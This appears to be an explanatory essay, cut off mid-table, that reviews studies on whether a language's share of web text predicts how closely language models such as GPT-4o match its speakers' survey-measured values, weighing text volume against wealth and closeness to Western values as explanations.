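# Does the amount of digital text in a language predict how well language models reflect its speakers' values?

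## How digital text and value alignment are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text on the web, where most of the world's 7,000 or so languages hardly appear. Because text carries opinions as well as facts, researchers have asked whether models reflect speakers' values less accurately when a language has little text online. They use the term *cultural value alignment* for how closely a model's answers to questions about values match those of a given population.

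*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) gives Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, 54 million native speakers and 0.0001% of the world's websites. German has 95 million native speakers and 5.4% of websites, which is less than twice as many speakers but 54,000 times as many websites. If the amount of text predicts how well a model reflects speakers' values, its answers to a survey on family, religion and politics should be fairly close to the German public's and far from Hausa speakers'. But the gap could be small, or have little to do with the amount of text, if the model learns Hausa speakers' views from English text about Nigeria or if its developers train it to answer everyone in much the same way.

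Text in a language can enter a model's training at two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks up nearly everything it learns about how Hausa speakers write about marriage or government, in their own words, at this stage. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on sample instructions, human ratings of its answers and written principles. This stage uses far less text, but it shapes how the model answers, including whether it takes a side. English dominates both stages. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, quoted by Kazemi and colleagues, most of the pretraining data and most of the alignment data are in English. Measures of web text are relevant only to pretraining.

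### Counting text

The usual measure of digital text is *web share*, the percentage of websites whose content is in a given language. The figures come from W3Techs, which surveys the technologies websites use. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English at 49.5%, Spanish at 6.0%, German at 5.9% and Chinese at 1.3% for 15 August 2026.

According to W3Techs' *Technologies Overview*, these numbers come from a sample of many millions of sites, which it calls "the relevant web" and which leaves out empty sites, duplicates and redirects. W3Techs counts websites rather than pages, so a three-page site counts as much as a newspaper's archive. It does not treat subdomains as separate sites, so all the blogs on wordpress.com count as one. A language's share of websites can therefore be a very poor measure of how much text it has online. Chinese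 has less than a quarter of German's web share, yet *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents a large open collection of non-English web text, lists 544 billion words of Mandarin against 262 billion of German.

Some changes in the figures probably don't reflect changes in the web itself. According to W3Techs' *Historical quarterly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2025), English fell from 61.9% in July 2022 to 49.3% in August 2025, while German rose from 3.0% to 5.9%. W3Techs gives no cause, but a change in the sample or in how it detects languages seems likelier than a doubling of German's share of the web in three years. The figures also depend on which sites are counted. In March 2026, W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by ranking* (2026) put German at 8.3% of the top 1,000 sites but 4.0% of the top 100,000.

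The figures are imprecise for languages with little web content. Kazemi and colleagues call a language *low-resource* if it has less than 0.1% of web content, and only 38 languages are above that threshold. W3Techs' public pages don't give exact figures below it. W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026) lists Hausa only as "less than 0.1%". The 0.0001% in Kazemi and colleagues' table means one website in a million, rounded to one significant digit. In a sample of many millions, that could be a few dozen sites. Shona, a language of Zimbabwe with 6.5 million native speakers, has the same 0.0001%.

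People who count words instead of sites usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes regular snapshots of the web. Its October 2026 snapshot has 2.16 billion pages. Developers and academics filter these snapshots into training corpora, which changes the mix of languages a great deal. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) compares four open corpora using the same tokenizer, a program that splits text into words or parts of words called tokens. English made up 78% of the tokens in FineWeb, 55% in HPLT 3.0, 38% in MADLAD-400 and 35% in HPLT 2.0. The common claim that half the web is in English is therefore one estimate among several, and a poor guide to what any particular model was trained on. Common Crawl considers English over-represented in its data and since December 2024 has invited speakers of other languages to send in web addresses.

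*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) gives word counts for HPLT 2.0, a dataset that a European academic consortium built from web crawls. Below, these counts appear next to the web shares that Kazemi and colleagues used, to show how well web share tracks the number of words.

| Language | Web share | Words in HPLT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.9% | 322 billion |
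| Russian | 4.1% | 541 billion |
| Portuguese | 3.7% | 146 billion |
| Turkish | 1.8% | 52 billion |
| Swahili | 0.0015% | 718 million |
| Filipino (Tagalog) | 0.0013% | 1.3 billion |
| Tajik | 0.0010% | 625 million |
| Hausa | 0.0001% | 153 million |
| Shona | 0.0001% | 24 million |

The same languages are rich or poor in text in both columns, but the size of the gap differs. Spanish has 59,000 times the web share of Hausa but only about 2,100 times the words. Hausa and Shona have the same web share, but Hausa has six times as much text. Web share therefore separates the top group from the bottom group well enough, but it is a poor way to rank languages within either group.

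Word counts also have faults. HPLT 2.0 counts words by the spaces between them, which doesn't work for Chinese or Burmese because neither routinely puts spaces between words. Token counts avoid that problem but depend on the tokenizer. Kazemi and colleagues report that OpenAI's newer tokenizer cut a sample of Hindi from 90 tokens to 31. A bulk crawl can also be much larger than the text a researcher can identify source by source. In *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) find roughly 7 million words of Hausa across the domains they tally, for a language they say has 80 to 100 million speakers.

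For values, who wrote the text may matter more than how much of it there is. About half a million of those 7 million Hausa words come from the international broadcasters BBC, Voice of America, Deutsche Welle and China Radio International. For up to 25 smaller languages in HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues found that more than half of the documents came from biblical websites; for Bemba, a language of Zambia, the figure rounds to 100%. A model can learn Bemba grammar from scripture, but it is much less clear what it would learn there about the opinions of Zambians in the 2020s. Some of the text is also labeled with the wrong language. Fluent readers who checked a sample of the Bosnian documents judged about 70% to be in another language, mostly Serbian.

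African languages rank lowest on nearly every measure. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that together they make up less than 0.5% of the more than four billion documents in FineWeb2, and that the 53 African languages with a Wikipedia edition account for less than 5% of all Wikipedia articles.

Some researchers prefer to sort languages into classes rather than count text. In 2020, Joshi and colleagues proposed six classes, from class 0, "The Left-Behinds", to class 5, "The Winners", based on raw text and labelled data, which is text annotated for a task such as spotting names. Labelled data is a useful addition because it reflects how much work researchers have put into a language. But six classes are coarse, and scholars do not always apply them alike. Adjovi and colleagues place Hausa in classes 3 to 4, while *Natural language processing for African languages*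 (2025) reports that Afrikaans is the only African language in class 3. It also argues for judging raw text by Common Crawl rather than Wikipedia, because recent models learn from far more than encyclopedias.

These measures of digital text are all proxies for a model's training data. OpenAI has not published the language mix of GPT-4o's training data, so nobody outside the company can compare the model's answers with the amount of text it was trained on in each language.

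### Asking people about their values

Most studies measure human values with the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has covered nearly 100 countries. Its latest wave, Wave 7, surveyed representative random samples of adults in 66 countries, and interviewers used each country's official language or languages. In one item, respondents say how far they agree that "It is a duty towards society to have children." Other questions cover religion, immigration, corruption, the role of women and the merits of democracy, on scales of three to ten points.

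The Values Survey Module (VSM) is much shorter. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede designed it to compare countries on six dimensions, among them individualism and acceptance of unequal power. It has 24 questions, four per dimension. The first asks respondents to imagine an ideal job and to say how important it would be to have enough time for their personal or home life, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or none). For individualism, the 2013 version combines the average answers to four such questions about a job:

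individualism = 35 × (security − home time) + 35 × (respected job − interesting work) + constant

Low numbers mean high importance, so a group that cares more about free time and interesting work than about security and a job its family respects scores as individualist. The constant only shifts the results into a convenient range. When a chatbot answers the module, the multiplier turns a half-point shift on a single question into a 17.5-point change in the score.

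The choice of survey also determines which populations a researcher can study. Published Hofstede scores describe countries, so Nigeria's scores don't separate Hausa speakers from Yoruba and Igbo speakers. WVS records include the language of the interview, so Kazemi and colleagues could average the answers of people who took the survey in Hausa. They kept only languages with at least 175 respondents.

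### Scoring a model

Kazemi and colleagues measure alignment by comparing a model's average answers with people's. They asked the model 94 WVS questions in the local language, told it to answer as a citizen of the country, and averaged its answers to each question over three runs. They counted an error when the model's average differed from the human average by at least half of the human average. For example, if people average 8 and the model averages 4, that counts as an error. A language's error rate is the share of the 94 questions that produce an error.

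The rule is easy to understand, but it treats the two ends of a scale differently. On a ten-point scale where people average 2, an answer of 3 counts as an error. If the scale is reversed, so that 2 becomes 9 and 3 becomes 8, the same disagreement does not count as one. A model that answered 5 to every ten-point question would make no error wherever the human average was between 3.4 and 9.9. Comparing averages also misses divisions within a country. If half the people answer 1 and the other half 10, a model that answers 5.5 matches the average exactly, although nobody gave that answer or one close to it.

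Comparing whole distributions deals with that last problem. The researcher collects many answers from the model, or reads the probability it assigns to each option, and measures how much the resulting distribution overlaps with the human one. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Durmus and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used this method with questions from the WVS and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey.

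A third approach compares how topics rank by popularity. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report each reply. A second model labelled the replies for or against. The researchers then compared the share in favour on each topic with the share in the real population, using *Spearman rank correlation*, which is 1 if both put the topics in the same order of popularity and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The score ignores the level of support. If a population's support for three policies is 20%, 40% and 60%, a model that gives 40%, 60% and 80% still scores 1. The score also needs a baseline, because most pairs of countries in the study correlate with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95 (on an ordinary correlation of these shares), so a model that reproduced American opinion exactly would probably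 score well against Denmark. The researchers also checked how consistent each model's answers were from one run to the next, because inconsistent answers limit how high any score can be.

The last measure is distance on a cultural map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced WVS answers to two axes, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. A model that answers the same questions can be placed on the map and scored by its distance from a country. Kazemi and colleagues cite work by Vimalendiran (2024) that placed most models near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The map is useful for seeing which region a model resembles but less useful for measuring alignment, since two populations can share a point and still disagree about a great deal.

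### Reading a correlation

Researchers relate text to alignment by plotting one against the other and fitting a line. Web shares run from 0.0001% to about 50%, so on an ordinary scale nearly every language would be bunched at the left edge. Kazemi and colleagues therefore take the base-10 logarithm, which turns each tenfold increase into one step, so going from 0.001% to 0.01% counts the same as going from 1% to 10%. Hausa and German are 4.7 steps apart. They chose this scale because model performance tends to improve by a steady amount each time the data grows by the same factor, a pattern that Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020. The logarithm also makes errors in small shares matter more. Putting Hausa at 0.001% of websites instead of 0.0001% moves it a whole step, about three times as far as putting English at 78% of the text instead of 35%.

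The *variance explained*, or R², measures how well the line fits. It is the share of the differences in one quantity that the line attributes to the other, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose four languages have web shares of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and a model's error rates for them are 15%, 15%, 30% and 30%. The best line falls by six points for each tenfold increase in text, and R² is 0.8. This is a close fit, but it does not show that more text reduces errors. Suppose people in rich countries speak the first two languages and people in poor countries speak the last two. Within each pair, ten times the text makes no difference to the error rate. Wealth accounts for the whole pattern, and text correlates with error rates only because rich countries have more of it. Wealth is then a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both quantities and so produces a correlation between them.

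In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) compared the number of speakers of a language with the number of language models for it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. With both on logarithmic scales, the number of speakers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304), and the slope implies that a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Occhini and colleagues attribute Europe's lead in small languages partly to the European Union's support for them.

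### Knowledge, prediction and default values

Even a perfect score would be ambiguous because it could measure any of three things. The first is how accurately a model states facts about a culture, such as which festivals people in Kano celebrate or how a Hausa wedding proceeds. The second is how well it predicts what people there would tell an interviewer about the duty to have children. The third is how closely the values it expresses by default match theirs, for example when someone asks it in Hausa for advice about having children without mentioning Nigeria or a survey.

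A model can predict a group's survey answers without giving similar answers itself, just as an American sociologist may predict Nigerian answers very well and share few of them. The model could learn to predict those answers from English sources alone, including the WVS's own published results, with hardly any Hausa in its training data. Prediction is therefore the task least likely to require text in the language itself, although such text may still help.

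The studies differ in which of these they test. Kazemi and colleagues told the model whose answers to give, so their error rate mostly measures prediction. Rystrøm and colleagues wanted to measure "default" alignment. Because real users seldom state their nationality, they named no country and used the language of the prompt as a proxy for culture. One weakness of this method is that a prompt in Portuguese may come from Portugal or Brazil, where people answer the WVS differently.

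## The view that more text gives better value alignment

If a model reflects German speakers' values better than Hausa speakers' values, the most direct explanation is that it was pretrained on more German text. People express opinions in what they write, openly in a newspaper column and less openly in a story about an ungrateful son. Those opinions affect which words come next, so a model that learns to predict the text also learns something about the opinions. After training on a great deal of German writing about marriage, it can predict fairly well what Germans will tell an interviewer about marriage. It has seen very little Hausa writing, so for Hausa it relies on patterns from other languages, mostly English.

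On this view, extra text always helps, but by less and less, because much of the hundredth million pages repeats opinions already in the first million. Kazemi and colleagues plot web share on a logarithmic scale for this reason. The view assumes, plausibly, that survey answers follow the same pattern as models' general performance. But a model can keep getting better at predicting German text by learning about football and tax law, which have little to do with what Germans think about divorce.

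Kazemi and colleagues also assume that the text in a language carries its speakers' values and covers the range of those values evenly, so that left-wing and right-wing views, for example, are equally present. They doubt both assumptions. Scientific websites contain few opinions, social media users tend to be young, and people without internet access post nothing. If the people who write Hausa online were mostly young graduates in cities, ten times as much of their writing would improve a model's picture of young urban graduates but might not improve its picture of farmers outside Kano.

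*Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (2024) compares WVS answers with answers from models of various sizes. It finds weak correlations for non-Western countries, especially in Asia, and also attributes them to English-heavy training data.

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) provides the closest thing to direct evidence for the mechanism. It counts documents in the pretraining data instead of using websites as a proxy, and examines what a model writes about the food and clothing of 110 cultures. The less often a culture appeared in documents about food, the more the model's answers included material from other cultures (a rank correlation of −0.52). There was hardly any link for clothing (−0.10).

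Food and clothing are matters of knowledge, where the role of text is less controversial than it is for values. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) also reports that models are more accurate about the structure of languages with more digital resources. The food result concerns documents that mention a culture, which need not be in its language. Text about Nigerians differs from text by Hausa speakers, and a language's share of web text doesn't measure either very well.

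### The test on 21 languages

In October 2024 Kazemi and colleagues published a test of the link between the amount of text in a language and value alignment in two OpenAI models, GPT-4-turbo and the newer GPT-4o. They preferred languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Greek, Burmese and Amharic, because text in a language like Spanish mixes the values of some twenty countries. They made exceptions for English, Spanish and Portuguese, which they paired with the United States, Peru and Brazil. The test covered 21 country-language pairs and used survey answers from 29,590 people, about 1,400 per pair. Thirteen of the languages are above the study's cutoff of 0.1% of web content. The eight below it are Hindi, Burmese, Swahili, Filipino, Tajik, Amharic, Hausa and Shona.

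The researchers selected 94 of the 259 core questions in Wave 7. They dropped questions that depend on a person's own life, such as how happy people are, and questions of fact, such as which countries sit on the UN Security Council. They also dropped 17 questions that at least one country's survey had left out. Native speakers then compared each local questionnaire with the English one. Where the two differed, the researchers noted the difference but kept the local wording, because that was what people had answered.

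Each prompt used the language of the question and the name of the country to indicate whose values the model should express. The researchers ran every question three times, which produced 5,922 answers per model (94 × 21 × 3). They scored the answers with the 50% rule, which counts an average answer as an error if it differs from the human average by at least half of that human average. They then compared the 21 error rates with the logarithm of web share.

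### What the test found

Web share accounts for 44% of the variation in error rate between languages for GPT-4o (R² = 0.44) and 72% for GPT-4-turbo. R² measures how closely error rates follow web share, so a model could answer nearly every question correctly in all 21 languages and still have an R² of 0.44 if its few errors followed web share to the same degree. Kazemi and colleagues are therefore wrong when they sometimes describe the GPT-4o figure as 44% of the model's "ability" to mimic a society's values.

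There were many errors, however, and they followed the pattern that the text-volume view predicts. The error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the least text than for those with the most. Kazemi and colleagues name Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan among the places where GPT-4o was furthest from the survey, and Hausa, Shona, Amharic and Tajik have the smallest web shares of the languages in the sample.

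The pattern doesn't depend on setting the error threshold at 50%. The link with web share grows stronger as the threshold rises to about 60%, then weakens. At 10%, the link is weaker and nearly every language has a high error rate. GPT-4o made at least small errors about speakers of nearly every language, but its large errors were mostly about speakers of languages with little text.

Error rates for the two groups of languages were similar on most topics, but the low-resource group did worse on security, ethical values, and political culture and regimes. The gap on security is weak evidence about values, because seven of the ten security questions are about how often robberies, drug sales, street fights and the like occur in the respondent's neighbourhood. Another ten of the 94 questions are about how often things such as bribery or fair counting happen in the country's elections. Answering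 these questions well requires knowledge of life in Harare or Dushanbe, or at least of what people there say about it. More text may help with that, but getting street crime in Harare wrong is not the same as misjudging people's values.

The other two topics are a better test. The ethics questions include whether divorce, abortion or a man beating his wife can be justified, and the questions on political regimes include views on rule by a strong leader or by religious law. Results for the low-resource languages were worse on these topics too, although the 50% rule is strictest when people answer near the bottom of a scale, as they often do on such questions.

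Kazemi and colleagues also came close to testing the mechanism itself. They expected people to argue more online about questions that divide them, which would give a model more text on those questions and lead it to make fewer errors on them. They measured division by the spread of the survey answers and found almost no link with error rates. This is only mild evidence against the text-volume view, because the spread of answers is not a good guide to how much people write about a subject. For example, nearly everyone agrees that stealing is wrong, but there is still a great deal of text about theft.

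#### The languages that don't fit

The model reflected the values of Swahili and Hindi speakers better than those languages' shares of the web would suggest. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that this is because English is common in Kenya and India, so the model learned about Kenyans and Indians from English text. If they are right, the text-volume view would have to be revised to refer to the amount of text about a population in any language. The number of Swahili websites would be only a rough indicator of that amount.

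But English is also an official language in Nigeria and Zimbabwe, where GPT-4o did worst. The explanation could plausibly still hold for Hausa, because most Hausa speakers live in northern Nigeria, while much of the country's English writing comes from the south. The same defense doesn't obviously work for Shona, which most Zimbabweans speak. With only eight low-resource languages, it is easy to find an explanation that fits two of them but conflicts with the others.

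English, German and Japanese were outliers at the other end. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model further on data chosen for those languages. If so, part of the advantage at the top of the scale comes from the developer's choices, which web share doesn't measure.

The link between web share and error rate weakened when they removed English, Spanish and Portuguese, which have many speakers outside the country each was paired with. They read this as a "spillover" effect, in which Peru, for example, benefits from Spanish text written elsewhere. But the result fits poorly with the view it is meant to support. Web share should be a cleaner measure for languages spoken mainly in one country, because nearly all the text comes from the population surveyed. If models learn about Hausa speakers from Hausa text, the link should be at least as strong among these languages.

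Removing English could also weaken the link by narrowing the range of web shares. English has by far the largest share in the sample, and without it the range falls from 5.7 orders of magnitude to 4.7. A narrower range usually lowers R² even when the underlying relationship stays the same. So the weaker link neither shows that spillover exists nor refutes the text-volume view.

#### From GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o

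The gap in error rates between low-resource and high-resource languages was ten percentage points smaller for GPT-4o than for the other model. This was partly because GPT-4o made fewer errors in low-resource languages and partly because it made more in high-resource ones, including American English.

Kazemi and colleagues infer that GPT-4-turbo relied more on scraped web text, and that OpenAI used new data and methods to improve GPT-4o in other languages. This would explain both the smaller gap and the fall in R² from 0.72 to 0.44. It would also mean that a developer can weaken the link without more text in languages such as Hausa appearing online. Text volume does not easily explain the rise in errors for English, because the amount of English text on the web did not shrink between the two models. Something else must have caused that rise, whether a different mixture of data, a change in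 post-training or a side effect of the scoring.

### How much 21 languages can show

The languages in the sample form two clusters. Thirteen have web shares between 0.2% and 50%, and seven have 0.0025% or less. Only Hindi, at 0.04%, lies between them. The difference between the high-resource and low-resource averages accounts for about 86% of the variation in log web share, calculated from the shares that Kazemi and colleagues list. The fitted line is therefore mostly a comparison of thirteen high-resource languages with eight low-resource ones, including Hindi. It is poor evidence that a language already in the upper group would gain from more text, and anything else that separates the two groups could fit the error rates about as well.

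Twenty-one points also leave a wide margin of error around R². Kazemi and colleagues give none, so the calculation that follows is not theirs. It uses the *Fisher transformation*, a standard way of putting a range around a correlation. The steps are:

1. Take the square root of R² to get the size of the correlation, r.
2. Convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which varies from sample to sample in a roughly normal way.
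3. Work out the standard error of z, which depends only on the number of points: 1/√(21 − 3) = 0.236.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, or 0.462, to get a 95% interval for z.
5. Convert both ends back to r and square them.

| Step | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| r | 0.663 | 0.849 |
| z | 0.799 | 1.251 |
| 95% interval for z | 0.337 to 1.261 | 0.789 to 1.713 |
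| 95% interval for r | 0.325 to 0.851 | 0.658 to 0.937 |
| 95% interval for R² | 0.11 to 0.72 | 0.43 to 0.88 |

Neither interval includes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the link in either model. But the strength of the link is uncertain. For GPT-4o, web share could account for anywhere from a tenth to nearly three quarters of the differences between languages. These ranges are themselves approximate, because the method assumes a random sample without clusters, and the researchers chose the languages deliberately.

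The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the fall from 72% to 44% is uncertain. However, both models answered the same questions in the same languages, which allows a paired test that is more sensitive than comparing the intervals. Its result depends on how closely the two models' error rates follow each other from language to language. If they correlate at 0.8, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, compared with about 7% if they correlate at 0.7. The fall may well be real, but the evidence is too weak to support much of a theory about how OpenAI changed its training.

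### Leaving out Mandarin

Kazemi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the 21 languages, but an earlier version of their analysis included it. That version put every question on a scale of 1 to 10 and counted an answer as wrong if it was three points off. Mandarin and Indonesian had the highest error rates of all the high-resource languages, well above what Mandarin's web share would predict. The researchers later abandoned this scoring method because it confounded the type of scale with the size of the error, and they dropped Mandarin at the same time.

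One of their reasons for excluding Mandarin is sound. The survey in China left out 18 of the questions they wanted, including some on elections, neighbourhood security and civil war, and keeping Mandarin would have meant losing those questions for every language. But excluding it affected the result by removing a language that didn't fit the trend and keeping questions on security, one of the three topics where the low-resource languages did worst.

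Their other reason is that Chinese text is a poor guide to what Chinese people think. They cite reports that spam, pornography and gambling terms fill much of GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary, and point to state censorship. This may well explain why the model did badly in Mandarin, but it is not a good reason to leave Mandarin out of a test of whether the amount of text predicts alignment. If a language can have plenty of text and still score badly because of who writes or censors that text, the amount of text is a less reliable predictor than the remaining 21 languages suggest. The researchers also kept Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese, although Russia, Iran and Vietnam censor the web too.

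Mandarin would be an even bigger outlier if the scale counted words instead of websites. It would rank above German, among the languages with the most text, but its error rate would be just as high.

Native speakers also checked a Taiwanese and a Kazakh version of the survey, but neither is among the 21 pairs. In a sample this small, a few reasonable decisions about which languages to keep and how to define an error can change R² a lot. None of this suggests that the researchers were looking for a good fit.

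The largest gap in Kazemi and colleagues' evidence is that they did not control for income per head or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries. They think both may matter a good deal, and they call their findings "correlative rather than causative". Their low-resource languages come from Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia, Kenya, Tajikistan, Myanmar, India and the Philippines, none of which is rich. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It tested ten models on 20 countries and found that alignment correlates strongly with web content and also with national GDP.

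### Later evidence

GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are both old models by now, and GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on their successors with a comparable set of languages, so the 44% and 72% figures can't be assumed to hold for today's chatbots.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) comes closest in its choice of models, putting 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It covers thirteen countries but only seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Only Hindi is below the 0.1% line, so the study can't show whether the gap for languages like Hausa has closed. It also reports that mentioning a country often changed the models' answers a great deal, but not always towards the answers people there had given. This matters for the older test because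 Kazemi and colleagues named a country in every prompt, since earlier work had found that this brings answers closer to the country's own. If that works better for some countries than for others, part of the difference in error rates reflects how models respond to a country's name.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared the answers of language models, including GPT-5, with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries on 144 questions. They asked each model to estimate what percentage of a country's people would choose each option, then scored the estimates by how far they would have to shift along the answer scale to match the survey, with 1 being a perfect match. With the questions in English, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, against 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for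 Egypt. Liu and colleagues suggest that the wide availability of English and Spanish text explains the high scores. But they also found surprisingly high scores for Slovakia and Mongolia, and conclude that corpus size is "still insufficient" to estimate alignment.

They also calculated how well the average answer of all the countries would have matched each country. For Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, that average did better than DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore score well on Mongolia by giving answers near the middle of world opinion, without having learned anything about Mongolians. So Mongolia and Slovakia are no longer good counterexamples to the text-volume view, and Chile is no longer a good example in its favour. DeepSeek-R1 matches the United States about as well as the world average does. It matches some other developed countries better than the average does, but most countries worse,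 particularly developing countries such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. An explanation based on wealth would fit this pattern just as well as one based on text.

Some models trained to be strong in other languages also don't behave as the view predicts. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) places models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, is no closer to Arab values, and three Qwen2.5 models trained on a great deal of Chinese are all on the self-expression side of the map, with the Western models. These results count against the idea that the mixture of languages in the training data determines a model's values. They count less against the narrower claim that Kazemi and colleagues tested, because the map rests on ten questions, which the researchers asked in English. Arabic training might affect a model's answers in Arabic but leave its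 answers in English almost unchanged.

The largest test by number of languages found no gap. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) gave 19 models moral dilemmas in 107 languages. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups, for example a boy or an elderly man. The researchers varied the age, sex, fitness, social status, species and number of those at risk. For each of these six factors, they recorded how often a model spared one kind of victim over the other. They then compared the six percentages with those from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected some 40 million human decisions. Their misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of percentages, from 0 for a perfect match to a maximum of 2.45.

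For most models, misalignment had almost no correlation with the number of people who speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B, the best-aligned model overall, had misalignment scores of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.54 in Arabic, an average of 0.54. Its average was 0.53 in six much smaller languages that Jin and colleagues list for comparison, including Maltese, Icelandic and Luxembourgish. The models' answers still varied by language. In Georgian and Filipino, for example, Llama 3.1 70B placed more value on animals' lives than it did in other languages.

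This is the best evidence against the text-volume view, but it falls some way short of refuting it. Jin and colleagues counted speakers, and a language can have many speakers and little text. Hindi has 350 million native speakers and 0.04% of websites in the table that Kazemi and colleagues compiled, while Greek has 13.5 million and 0.5%. If models did badly in Hindi and Hausa and well in Greek and Icelandic, a correlation with the number of speakers could easily fail to show it. The human answers came from people who chose to play an online game, who in a poor country are unlikely to resemble the general population, whereas the WVS interviews a representative sample. The dilemmas were also translated with Google Translate, although workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the quality in 44 of the languages. And a model can give sensible answers about whether to spare a child or a pensioner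 but still misrepresent what people in Kano think about divorce.

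## The view that wealth and closeness to Western values explain the link

Germany differs from northern Nigeria in more than the number of websites in its main language. It is far richer, pollsters have studied German opinion for decades, and journalists write about the country in English every day. Germans' views on religion and divorce are also closer to those chatbots tend to express. Any of these differences could make a model more accurate about Germans than about Hausa speakers. If they explain the gap, a language's share of web text predicts value alignment only because languages spoken in rich, Western countries tend to have more of it, and another million Hausa web pages would help very little.

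Wealth could affect both how much people write online and how often researchers survey them. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, point out that people outside rich Western societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to write things that AI companies can easily collect. They cite a United Nations estimate that 3.6 billion people, almost half the world, had no internet access in 2023. Researchers also survey rich countries more often. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which compares models with successive waves of the WVS, includes countries that missed some waves because requiring every wave would have favoured countries with more resources. Survey results are also text, mostly in English, and Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, think it highly likely that current models have memorised the WVS's questions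 and results.

Closeness to Western values, unlike wealth, can produce the link even if the model knows nothing about the country. Suppose a model gives roughly American answers whatever country the prompt names. It will be nearly right about Canada and badly wrong about Pakistan. Its errors will correlate fairly well with web share because the languages of Western countries tend to have plenty of text, even though the model has learned nothing from that text except the English.

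These two explanations usually predict the same result, but they differ for a rich country whose values are far from American ones. Models should do well on such a country if their accuracy depends on research and news coverage, and badly if it depends on closeness to American values.

### How much depends on the United States

Sukiennik and colleagues found that alignment correlates with both web text and wealth. In a study reported in April 2025, they gave ten models Hofstede's Values Survey Module and told them to answer as an average person from one of 20 countries. They asked about every country in all 20 of the countries' main languages and averaged three runs. The models' answers stayed close to a moderate world average whatever the country or language. India ranked as the best-aligned country on plain error only because Indians' real scores are close to that average.

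To avoid rewarding a model for this kind of luck, they use a *deviation ratio*:

deviation ratio = country's average distance from the world average ÷ model's average error for that country

Suppose a country's real scores are 24 points from the world average and the model misses them by 12. The ratio is 2. If another country is 8 points from the average and the model misses by 8, the ratio is only 1, although the error is smaller. A model that gave the world average for every country would score exactly 1 each time, because its error would equal the country's distance from the average. A ratio above 1 therefore suggests that the model has picked up something about how the country differs from the rest. Below 1, the world average would have been a better guess. (This follows from their formula. Their prose describes the top half of the ratio as the model's distance from the average, not the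 country's.)

The United States scored 1.99 and Germany came next at 1.13. Japan, India and Spain were just above 1. The other fifteen countries, three quarters of the sample, scored below 1, down to Bangladesh at 0.59, which means the models did worse for them than the world average would have.

Sukiennik and colleagues report very strong correlations between this ratio and both web content and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. But they used total GDP, not GDP per person, so the second correlation reflects the size of economies more than how rich people are. India and Indonesia, for example, have large economies but low incomes. The study's figures for web content are also rough. Each country gets the whole web share of its main language, so Portugal's figure includes Brazil's websites.

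They note that every other country is far behind the United States on both alignment and web content, but they don't report the correlation without the United States. The following calculation, which is not theirs, pairs their ratios with the 2024 web shares that Kazemi and colleagues printed for the main languages of 15 of the 20 countries.

| Country | Deviation ratio | Web share of main language |
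|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.99 | 49.7% |
| Germany | 1.13 | 5.4% |
| Japan | 1.03 | 4.5% |
| India | 1.02 | 0.04% |
| Spain | 1.02 | 5.9% |
| Philippines | 0.98 | 0.0013% |
| China | 0.87 | 1.2% |
| Iran | 0.83 | 1.3% |
| South Korea | 0.79 | 0.8% |
| Russia | 0.77 | 4.1% |
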